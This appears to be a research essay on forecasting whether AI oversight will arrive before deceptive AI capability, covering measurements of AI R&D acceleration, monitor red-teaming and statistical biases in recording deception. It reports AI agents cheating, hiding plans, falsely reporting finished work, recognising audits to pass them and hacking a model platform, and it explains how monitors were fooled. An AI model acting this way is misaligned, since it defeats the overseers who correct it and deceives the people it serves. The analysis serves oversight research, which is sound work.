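METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The central result, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), is that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95%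 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check that guess, whereas ErnestScribbler was able to reanalyse the time horizons. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. The 80% figure is therefore expert testimony and deserves some weight as such.

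Reports from staff are even harder to use. In a survey by METR (2026), participants said that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 and its speed by a median of 3. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Small surveys can also contain simple errors. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that its models could not automate research and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a no.

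When tests saturate, a capability can be recorded later than it emerged. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but that the company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

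#### Pretraining loss

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and its *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, all measured on the same private sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other fits put the speedup at between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's follow-up note.

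The ratio is high partly because the earlier decline was slow. If the loss had been falling by 0.04 a year before 2026, the same recent decline would be only 3.9 times as fast. Anthropic's loss fell more steadily before 2026, and its acceleration is less clear.

The broader capability indexes also show no break in trend at the point where loss accelerates. Loss covers only the first stage of training, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that their capability scores were 127 and 149. If reinforcement learning also makes models better at deception, deceptive capability could arrive without any change in the loss curve.

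### Oversight

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI companies publish three measures: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development at the time, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary (2026).

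The second measure, which concerns the company's ability to oversee and intervene in what agents do on its own systems, is the one that bears on the oversight time. A high score would be good news, but it wouldn't show that adequate oversight had arrived, because a monitor can check every action and still be fooled by a deceptive agent. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators verify figures like these. They would also need to test whether agents can fool the monitors.

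In one such test, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks, playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors could not read the researcher's notes and planning. If they had, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for the models of early 2026 to beat, because those models had to write out their reasoning to do anything difficult. That conclusion depends on the premise that models must write out their reasoning, and by September OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

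The evidence from *alignment audits* has a similar weakness. In an audit, researchers look for dangerous goals by observing how a model behaves in trial situations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argues first that audits of Claude Opus 4.6 found no such goals, and then that the model could not have undermined the audits. The second claim means that the capability time had not yet arrived. Anthropic supports it with exercises on deliberately misaligned models, some exploratory interpretability work, and the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. That limited reliability will disappear as models improve, even if the audits stay as good as they are.

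A model that recognises an audit can behave well until it is over. As an invented example, suppose researchers think a model has a 50% chance of being deceptive, and their audit catches 80% of deceptive models and never flags an honest one. A clean result then lowers the probability of deception to 17%. If deceptive models recognise the audit 60% of the time and always pass when they do, the audit catches 32% of them, and a clean result lowers the probability only to 40%.

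No measure tracks oversight the way the time-horizon chart tracks capability. The closest is the rate of known misbehaviour in Anthropic's audits, which EleutherAI used in its model of the oversight race. That rate has fallen quickly, which could mean that the models are behaving better or that they are hiding more of their misbehaviour.

### Recording small races

The race between oversight and deceptive capability happens once, but smaller versions of it happen whenever developers release a new generation of models. For each generation and each type of misbehaviour, researchers can check whether a working detector existed before the behaviour appeared. These races are already happening, unlike staged contests between two teams, so the main work is keeping good records.

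METR's catalogue of incidents is a useful start. It rates each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and on what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. The incidents come from companies' published reports, private disclosures to METR and cheating in METR's own tests. The catalogue lacks the other half of each race, the date when a detector for that behaviour first worked.

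To add it, the record-keepers need to decide in advance what "working" means. They might require a detector to catch 90% of cases with a false alarm rate of no more than 1%. They can test it on models that researchers have trained to misbehave, so they don't have to wait until the behaviour appears by itself. They should also record how each behaviour came to light. Here are four invented entries:

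| Behaviour | Detector works from | Behaviour known from | How it came to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on programming tests | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Routine monitoring | Oversight first |
| False reports of finished work | Generation 4 | Generation 4 | First week of the new detector | Order unknown |
| Hiding plans from overseers | Generation 5 | Generation 2 | New detector run on stored models | Capability first |
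| Doing badly on tests on purpose | No detector yet | No known case | Not applicable | Nobody could have seen it |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong, because "not observed" could mean either that a good detector found nothing or that no detector could have found anything.

### Deception enters the record late

In the summer of 2025, for example, METR used an AI system to read the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and found many cases of cheating (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). Those cases entered the record when METR had a way to read the reasoning. If an earlier model had cheated in the same way while nobody was reading its reasoning, the record would not include it.

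Let X be the date when a tool arrives that can see a certain kind of deception, and let Y be the date when a model can first carry it out. Nobody can record the deception before both dates have passed, so the recorded date is

max(X, Y),

the later of the two. If the tool came first, the recorded date is correct. If the deception came first, the recorded date is the date of the tool.

With the invented hazards of the running example, deceptive capability comes first in two thirds of races, but the records never show it coming first. It arrives after five years on average but is recorded after 11.7. Oversight takes ten years on average, so in the records it appears to arrive 1.7 years before capability, when on average it arrives five years after.

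This problem is worse than the one the Cox–Tsiatis theorem describes. The theorem assumes that the records correctly show which event arrived first, so we can estimate the first-arrival probability by counting. That assumption fails for data on the AI race, so counting gives the wrong probability.

An absence of recorded deception is just as misleading. After five years, 61% of the races still have no adequate tool, and none of those has any recorded deception. Yet in 63% of them, models can already deceive their overseers. The share is the same among all the races, so the absence of recorded deception gives the analyst no evidence about whether models can deceive.

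In two thirds of the races, the deception turns up on the day the tool starts to work, so it probably began earlier. With exact dates, the analyst could count these cases and recover the right answer. In practice, tools improve gradually and people take time to look, so a deception that is years old may turn up some months after the tool and make it seem that oversight came first. It is safer to treat any deception found soon after a new tool arrives as a race of unknown order, as in the second row of the invented table.

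Some successful deceptions are discovered in other ways, perhaps because a victim notices the damage. Suppose one in ten is discovered promptly, and the analyst drops every race whose order is unknown. From the remaining races, the analyst would estimate that oversight comes first 83% of the time, when the true figure is 33%.

Two further errors bias the data in the same direction. A model may gain the ability to deceive its overseers long before it uses it, which makes the recorded capability time even later. And developers may announce that a detector works when it has only caught the examples they thought to test, which makes the recorded oversight time too early. Publicity could partly offset these errors, since an AI system that fools its developers is more newsworthy than a detector that works, but only when someone discovers the deception.

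### Running new detectors on old models

In a *retrospective audit*, researchers run a new detector on stored copies of older models or on logs of what those models did. If the detector finds deception in a model from two years earlier, the capability is at least two years old. The researchers can then check earlier generations to place its first appearance between the last model with no detected deception and the first with it.

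They also have to rerun the old checks, because an old model counts only if its attempts would have fooled the overseers of its day. Unlike stored models, logs show what a model did in real use, when it had less reason to suspect a test, and what its overseers concluded at the time.

Even perfect audits can recover only part of what happened, because they can't begin until the new detector exists. The table shows this for the running example. Its last column counts only the races whose outcomes can be determined from the audited records.

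| Time from now | Capability truly first | Capability first in records without audits | Capability first in records with audits | Share of decided races credited to oversight, with audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.40 | 0 | 0.06 | 76% |
| 5 years | 0.52 | 0 | 0.13 | 66% |
| 10 years | 0.63 | 0 | 0.32 | 50% |
| No limit | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 33% |

After ten years, the audits have found half of the races that capability won, and the other half still have no tool to audit with. An analyst who counts only races with a known winner will conclude that the two sides have won equally often, although capability has won twice as often as oversight. Statisticians call this *right truncation*, which means that a case enters the data only if a certain event has happened by the time of the analysis. The bias shrinks as more tools arrive, so it is worst for a forecaster who needs an answer soon.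 Reporting the number of races without a tool at least shows how large the bias could be.

The audits also depend on how far back the companies' model archives go. If the archive covers the three years before each new detector, the audits can date the deceptive capability in only 26% of the races it won. In the others, the oldest stored model is already deceptive, so researchers learn that deception came before the detector but not when. Missed cases matter more, because if audits overlook one old deception in five and the analyst treats every clean result as correct, the records will show oversight winning 47% of races in the long run instead of 33%.

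### Few cases that resemble each other

Ten types of misbehaviour across five generations of models would give 50 small races, but they would not be 50 independent pieces of evidence. Successive models share training methods and data, and one good monitor may catch several types of misbehaviour. If the results of any two races have a correlation of 0.3, survey statisticians' usual formula puts the effective number of races at

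50 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) = 3.2.

An estimate that oversight comes first a third of the time would then have a standard error of 0.26 instead of 0.07. An error of 0.26 is too large to tell whether oversight usually comes before deceptive capability.

The capability series have the same weakness. OpenAI's loss data contain 13 models from one company. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in the three that concentrate on programming and mathematics. It found none in the fourth, but that measure had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, so the analysis might well have missed a real change.

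### Changing hazards

Past races are a guide to the next one only if the ratio of the hazards stays the same, and the capability series suggest that at least one hazard is changing. People who have studied the same series disagree about how it is changing.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the acceleration may compound. AI capability depends on both computing power and better methods, so doubling the overall pace of progress through better methods alone means finding them two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so discovery speeds up by less than their labour increases. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace takes four to nine times as much labour, and perhaps ten times now that the easier ideas are gone. If AI already provides that much, better AI could soon provide more, and the next doubling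 would come sooner than the last.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, sees two separate speedups. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then held steady. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning, and progress is not compounding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump in capability with no change in pace afterwards. Those models are still consistent with a one-time change of pace.

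The break in OpenAI's loss also has an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep decline should level off when the backlog runs out.

The following table applies these possibilities to the invented hazards.

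| Change from today | Probability that oversight comes first |
|---|---|
| Neither hazard changes | 0.33 |
| The hazard of deceptive capability doubles once, immediately | 0.20 |
| The hazard of deceptive capability doubles every year | 0.16 |
| Both hazards double every year | 0.33 |

The dispute between a single change of pace and a compounding one moves the answer from 0.20 to 0.16. Whether oversight speeds up along with capability moves it from 0.16 to 0.33. On these numbers, the missing oversight series matters more than another year of capability data. (The kind of acceleration still matters a great deal for how soon the first event comes.)

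Record-keepers can account for changing hazards by giving more weight to recent races, but this leaves them with less data to work with. It also worsens the bias towards oversight, because the fewest detectors have had time to arrive in recent races.

### What a comparison of trends can support

A 50% rise in a company's oversight score doesn't show that oversight is catching up with capability, even if its capability score rose by only 20% that year, because the two scores have different units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability – and capabilities generally – have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, as a temperature scale does. Even a well-built measure can have this problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2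 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A trend on one scale can still show that progress on that scale has sped up, but finding out which side is ahead requires testing oversight and deception against each other, as Engels and colleagues do in their oversight games. A company could run the best available monitor against each new generation of models and record the share of planted deceptions that the monitor catches.

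In a hypothetical example, the monitor catches 95% for one generation, 90% for the next and 83% for the one after. The odds of a catch start at 19 to 1 and roughly halve with each generation. If adequate oversight means catching at least 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the monitor falls below the standard about 2.3 generations after the first test. With only three data points, the rate of decline is uncertain. The monitor would meet the standard for 5.4 generations if the odds fell by a quarter each time, but for only 1.4 if they fell by two thirds.

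A forecaster can use this to get a rough date, with an uncertainty range, for one kind of deception and one standard of adequacy. The date will probably be too late, because the planted deceptions are ones that researchers thought of, and a capable model may find others that are harder to catch.

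## How should forecasters write and score race questions?

Forecasting websites have asked versions of the race question for years. The closest is Metaculus's *Will the control problem be solved before the creation of "weak" Artificial General Intelligence?* Volunteers enter probabilities, and the site publishes the median. The control problem is how to keep an advanced AI doing what people want, either by giving it suitable goals or by limiting what it can do. In December 2024, the 211 forecasts had a median of 1% and a mean of 4.5%. The median was still 1% in November 2025, when Metaculus listed the question beside Haifisch's *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, so that race is between two kinds of capability.

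The 1% has the form of a first-arrival probability, but weak AGI is not the same as deceptive capability. A system counts as weak AGI if it passes four tests, including a version of the Turing test and a set of language puzzles on which it must score at human level. A commenter on *AI risk timelines* argues that a system could pass all four without being dangerous. A system might also learn to fool its overseers before it passes them.

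The forecast chance of solving the control problem in time has fallen as AGI has come to seem closer. *AI safety and timelines*, an essay on Metaculus, reports that in April 2022 forecasters put that chance at 10% and expected the first AGI around 2037. By October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weak AGI was 3 September 2027.

The resolution rule makes the 1% forecast look more pessimistic than it is. The question resolves No even if someone solves the control problem after AGI but before superintelligence, when a solution might still prevent a disaster. This hardly mattered in 2022, because forecasters expected superintelligence about six months after AGI. But in October 2026, the forecast on a similar question was 28 months from weak AGI to superintelligence, which leaves more time for such a solution.

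Other markets are conditional, which changes what their numbers mean. In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?*, traders gave 3% in March 2026 to the answer that humanity delays AI for long enough to solve alignment first. That 3% applies only if the outcome is good, so for a trader who thinks a good outcome has a 50% chance, it becomes 1.5% overall. *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase AI capabilities?* is at 35% but is void if no AGI arrives by 2050. Its creator plans to settle it mainly by asking three leading AI systems, which would be poor judges of whether AI can deceive people.

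### Targets set by AI companies

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever and gave it four years to work out how to align superintelligent AI. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) explains that the team planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as capable as a human and use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic and, in an interview with Transformer, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. AI companies still expect AI to do much of the work on alignment.

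Forecasters turned the target into questions in two ways. On Metaculus, NMorrison (2023) asked whether OpenAI would announce by 30 June 2027 that it had solved the problem's core technical challenges. OpenAI could wrongly announce success or succeed without announcing it. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* depended on Yudkowsky's opinion. The market would also settle as No if the team dissolved without having succeeded in his view, so it closed on 20 May 2024, three years early. The market's creator had wanted a direct statement from Yudkowsky but accepted a retweet.

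In 2025, Amodei set Anthropic the target that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. "By 2027" could mean by the start of the year, which is now less than four weeks away, or by the end. A tool that finds most faults but misses deception could also meet the target as worded. In February 2026, interpretability still had only an exploratory part in Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not have undermined its safety audits.

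Amodei made a separate bet that, on its current trajectory, interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. This is close to a net probability because it describes where the research is heading if nothing cuts it short. In the same essay, he warned that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. These statements give rough timelines for both sides of the race, but no probability that interpretability arrives first.

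### Tournaments and expert panels

Larger forecasting projects have mostly asked about harm. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) between June and October 2022. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report the tournament's forecasts of an AI catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public (*Introducing LEAP*, 2025). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of the same kind of catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress.

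Probabilities of harm depend heavily on what counts as harm. FutureSearch's 2026 forecast gives a 59% chance that misaligned AI will do systemic damage to society by 2046. FutureSearch says the figure is so high because the question counts deliberate misuse and the erosion of democracy as misalignment.

The following table also includes a Metaculus (2025) question about what share of alignment experts in a 2029 survey will consider the techniques available then sufficient.

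| Question or target | Latest figure found | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Control problem solved before weak AGI | 1%, November 2025 | First-arrival probability, with weak AGI in place of deceptive capability |
| Oracle before general superintelligence | 77% from 149 forecasters, November 2025 | First-arrival probability for two kinds of capability |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved alignment | 1% from 218 forecasters, June 2026 | Probability of a statement by a fixed date |
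| Anthropic's interpretability goal | 2027, with no probability | Target date for something close to the oversight time |
| Alignment experts satisfied in 2029 | 19.8% from 37 forecasters, June 2026 | Expected share of people in a survey |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, in the 2022 tournament | 2.13% from superforecasters, 12% from experts | Probability of harm by a fixed date |
| AI catastrophe by 2050, in LEAP | 1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid progress, June 2026 | Probability of harm, given the pace of AI |

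None of these figures is the probability that oversight arrives before deceptive capability.

### Writing the question

A forecaster can foresee an event and still be scored wrong because of how the question was worded, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes. A 2026 LEAP survey came close to an example. Its experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

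The following procedure avoids most such problems:

1. Define each event by a measurement that someone will actually make. Test the best available tools for the oversight time, but for the capability time test the overseers that developers really use.
2. Name a judge and a replacement. When a trader asked what would happen to the Superalignment market if Yudkowsky died, the creator had to make up a rule.
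3. Put both events on the same clock. If oversight dates from a published paper and deception from a private test, a delay in publishing can change the winner.
4. Allow three outcomes by a fixed date: oversight first, capability first, or neither yet. A yes-or-no question about whether oversight comes first by 2031 combines the last two.
5. Set the lead that oversight needs in order to be useful.
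6. Ask each year for the probability of each event, given that neither has happened.
7. Ask separately how a delay in AI capability would change the answer. Describe who would impose the delay and what research could continue, so that everyone imagines the same policy.

The condition in step 6 matters because powerful AI could produce the oversight tool. The *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey* asked about the chance of developing a test for misalignment, and a commenter noted that an aligned superintelligence would probably develop one within days. A high probability could then mean that respondents expect the test to arrive after they need it. The commenter proposed asking only about futures in which AGI does not exist yet.

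#### A vague question rewritten

A usable version of the question "Will we learn to catch lying AI before AI gets good at lying?" might read as follows. The dates, thresholds and choice of judge are examples.

> Which will come first by 31 December 2031: adequate oversight, or an AI system that can deceive its overseers? Every quarter from January 2027, the UK AI Security Institute will test the strongest AI system in use at each of the five developers with the most computing power. It will train a copy of each system to deceive, then have the copy attempt 200 deceptions mixed in with 2,000 honest tasks. Developers will not see the tasks in advance. Adequate oversight arrives when, in two tests running, the best available tools catch at least 190 of every system's 200 deceptions and wrongly flag no more than 20 of its honest tasks. Deceptive capability arrives when, in two tests running,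 at least one system gets 100 or more deceptions past the overseers that its own developer uses. Each event dates from the first of its two tests, and deceptive capability counts as first if the dates are the same. If an audit of stored models shows that a system could have met the capability standard earlier, the earlier date applies. The answer is "oversight in time" if oversight arrives by the deadline and deceptive capability arrives neither before it nor within the following two years, "neither" if neither event has happened by the deadline, and "capability too soon" otherwise. The Institute will rule by 31 March 2034 and correct its ruling if audits before the end of 2035 change a date. Three people named when the question opens will take over if the Institute closes or loses access to the systems. If the judges cannot decide, the answer is "unknown". Each January, forecasters will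 also estimate the probability that each event will come first that year, if neither has happened yet, and the probability that deceptive capability has already arrived without anyone recording it. Suppose governments stop developers from training stronger systems for two years from January 2028 but leave oversight research alone. What would be the probability of "oversight in time"?

The Institute trains the copies to deceive because the question is whether a system can deceive, whether or not it normally tries. The test could still miss a system that deceives well enough to hide its ability during training, which is one reason to keep the models for later audits.

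Requiring a tool to pass two tests in a row guards against luck. A tool that catches 90% of one system's deceptions has about a 1% chance of catching at least 190 out of 200 in a single test. Over twenty tests, it has roughly a one-in-six chance of doing so at least once, but it is very unlikely to do so twice in a row. To pass reliably with all five systems, a tool would need to catch about 98% of deceptions, which is more than the 95% needed to pass a single test.

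With the invented hazards of 0.1 and 0.2 a year, "oversight in time" has a probability of 0.17. If the judges can always decide, "capability too soon" has a probability of 0.60 and "neither" has a probability of 0.22. Without the two-year lead, oversight would come first by the deadline with probability 0.26.

#### From yearly answers to a forecast

The yearly answers also produce a forecast for the whole period. Suppose a forecaster gives the following probabilities, again invented, for three successive years:

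| Year | Oversight first this year, if neither yet | Capability first this year, if neither yet | Oversight first by the end of the year | Capability first by the end of the year | Neither yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 2028 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 2029 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

The fourth and fifth columns are cumulative incidences. For oversight in 2028, the figure is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.08 = 0.12. Readers can see which year's assumption most affects the total, and apply the coherence test if the forecaster has also published separate timelines.

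Because hidden deception can make a lost race look open, the rewritten question also asks for the probability of an unrecorded win.

### When the question never resolves

Organisers usually score a probability by comparing it with what happened. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If every question resolves, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

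A proper scoring rule no longer rewards honest forecasts if the question is less likely to resolve under one outcome than the other. In the race, a successful deception may never come to light, or the people running the tournament may no longer be able to score the question. Suppose a forecaster believes that oversight has a 1/3 chance of coming first, and that the question always resolves if it does but resolves only half the time if capability comes first. The probability that capability wins and the question resolves is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as for oversight, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 1/2 instead of the 1/3 they believe.

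In general, let p be the forecaster's belief that oversight comes first, q the reported probability, and r the chance that the question resolves if capability comes first. If the organisers void unresolved questions, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + r(1 − p)q².

This is lowest when

q = p / (p + r(1 − p)).

For a true belief of 1/3, the best reports are:

| Chance that a capability win resolves the question | Best report |
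|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.83 |

When r is one half, honest forecasting raises the expected score from 0.167 to 0.185. Forecasters can drift away from it in good faith, because someone who tries to learn from past results will find that oversight won half of the races that resolved, and may conclude that 1/2 is right.

Prediction markets have the same problem even if every bet is settled, because money may be worth less after people lose control of AI. If a trader thinks oversight has a 1/3 chance of coming first, and values a dollar half as much if deceptive capability comes first, they will pay up to 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if oversight comes first. If half of the cases where capability comes first also go unresolved, that limit rises to 67 cents. The market *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060, what will have contributed to this?* is an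 extreme case, since its creator plans to settle it in 2060 and can do so only if humanity survives.

Organisers could correct the bias by giving extra weight to capability wins that resolve, but the right weight depends on the share that resolve, which nobody knows. If half of all capability wins resolve, each resolved win should count twice. If only a quarter resolve and the organisers still count each one twice, the forecaster's best report is 1/2 again.

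Question writers can also ask forecasters to predict the chance that a question won't resolve. In the example, a forecaster would give 1/3 each to a recorded win for oversight, a recorded win for capability, and "unknown". Honest forecasts then get the best expected score, as long as someone is left to record "unknown", so the rewritten question includes that answer. This option doesn't help if the judges wrongly record a successful deception as "neither".

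### Remedies for missing resolution

#### Early proxies

An early proxy is an event that people can observe before the race ends and that is evidence about which outcome will come first. The Metaculus question uses weak AGI, whose arrival would be public, as a proxy for deceptive capability.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the best monitor will catch at least 90% of planted deceptions in a test at the end of 2027. If the monitor succeeds, the forecaster thinks oversight will come first with probability 0.60, and if not, with probability 0.15. The overall probability is

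0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.33.

The test can score only the 40%. A second forecaster who also says 40% but replaces the 0.60 with 0.30 gets the same score, even though their probability that oversight comes first is 0.21. Scoring forecasts on proxies therefore rewards predicting the next test result, but doesn't check the assumption that links that result to the race. Developers may also train their monitors for a well-known test, which weakens the link.

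#### Short horizons

Yearly questions limit how long forecasters have to wait and make it more likely that someone will be there to score the answer. But they don't make hidden deception visible, so a question about 2028 may need an audit in 2030 before anyone can settle it.

One race also provides too few results to show who is good at forecasting it. Suppose one forecaster gives deceptive capability a 17% chance of coming first each year and another gives it 8%. If the first is right, their expected Brier scores differ by only (0.17 − 0.08)², or about 0.008 per question, while chance typically shifts the difference on a single question by about 0.07. The expected difference would reach twice its standard error only after around 280 independent yearly questions.

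Forecasters could write more questions about the small races between detectors and particular kinds of misbehaviour. These races are not independent, but the results would still show which forecasters regularly expect detectors to arrive earlier than they do.

#### Judging panels

A panel can settle questions that can't be settled by a single measurement. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned, relies on a "resolution council" that would give its best judgment on a set date. The list notes, however, that the council might know no more than the forecasters about the risk of extinction from a single training run.

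LEAP asked participants to predict what percentage of its members in 2030 would say the world looked most like a slow, moderate or rapid scenario of AI progress. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose "rapid". The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after critics objected.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows how far apart a belief and a forecast of a panel's verdict can be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks that most of the panel will choose "rapid" with probability 90% if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The probability of that verdict is then

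0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36.

Asking forecasters to predict the percentage of panellists is also a problem, because the best answer depends on the scoring rule. In titotal's example, the best answer is 35% if the organisers score squared errors and 20% if they score absolute errors. At least one LEAP participant admitted misreading the question.

A panel judging the AI race might make larger mistakes, because the systems it is judging may be deceiving it. Suppose it recognises 90% of oversight's wins but also credits oversight with 40% of capability's wins. A forecaster who believes oversight has a 1/3 chance of winning should predict a verdict for oversight with probability 0.57, which is further from that belief than the 1/2 that missing resolution produced. If the panel waits for audits of old models and so credits oversight with only 20% of capability's wins, the best answer is 0.43.

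The institute had good reasons to ask about a panel. It wanted questions it could score, and it thought a group's verdict more trustworthy than one person's. titotal suggests asking forecasters for both their own belief and their forecast of the verdict, and for what share of the panel would agree with them if they turned out to be right. For the race, organisers should also ask how often the panel would wrongly credit oversight. With error rates like those above, a forecast of 0.57 for the verdict implies a belief of (0.57 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40), or about 1/3.

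#### Scoring against other forecasters

Organisers can score forecasters without waiting for the outcome by rewarding accurate predictions of other people's forecasts. The 2022 tournament used this method, called *reciprocal scoring*, for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters.

People who did well on reciprocal scoring tended to see less risk. The median probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among all 30 AI experts, but 3% among the five who scored in the top fifth. The better forecasters may have been less worried, but superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Some evidence suggests that good reciprocal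 scorers are also accurate over short periods, but it is unclear whether this extends to decades.

In the AI race, this method would reward whatever view the group already holds. If everyone else reports 1/2 because past questions resolved selectively, a forecaster who believes 1/3 still scores best by predicting that the others will say 1/2. A forecaster with better evidence gains only if the group is likely to accept it before the scoring date. The method may encourage people to learn each other's arguments, but agreement among them is weak evidence about AI.

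Organisers could use ordinary scoring for the quarterly test results, which are public, and a panel with access to later audits for the race itself. They should publish forecasters' beliefs about the race separately, without scoring them. Forecasters may put less effort into unscored answers, but they have no reason to report 1/2 when they believe 1/3.

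## What should labs forecast when they can delay capability?

An AI company that can delay its own models controls part of the hazard it is trying to forecast. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after two incidents of its own. Anyone who forecasts a 1/3 chance that oversight comes first therefore has to specify the delay policy they are assuming, and a company choosing between policies needs a forecast for each.

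### What a delay is worth

Enough records of similar races would show how often oversight comes first. But by the Cox–Tsiatis theorem, they can't show whether a one-year pause would let oversight come first. That depends on what would happen after the date on which deceptive capability would otherwise have arrived, and records of first arrivals stop at that date.

Two worlds could have identical records, with oversight coming first in a third of races. In one, whenever deceptive capability comes first, adequate oversight would follow six months later. In the other, it would take another twenty years. Delaying deceptive capability by a year would make oversight come first every time in the first world, but wouldn't change which comes first in the second.

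The company needs a net probability. Take the running example with independent arrival times, and suppose a pause doesn't affect oversight research. During a one-year pause that starts today, nothing competes with oversight, so it arrives with its net probability of 0.095. If it doesn't arrive, the race resumes and oversight wins a third of the time:

0.095 + 0.905 × 1/3 = 0.40.

For a ten-year pause, the same calculation gives 0.75. A company that mistakenly used the ten-year cumulative incidence (0.32) instead of the net probability (0.63) would get 0.54 and underestimate the pause's benefit by half.

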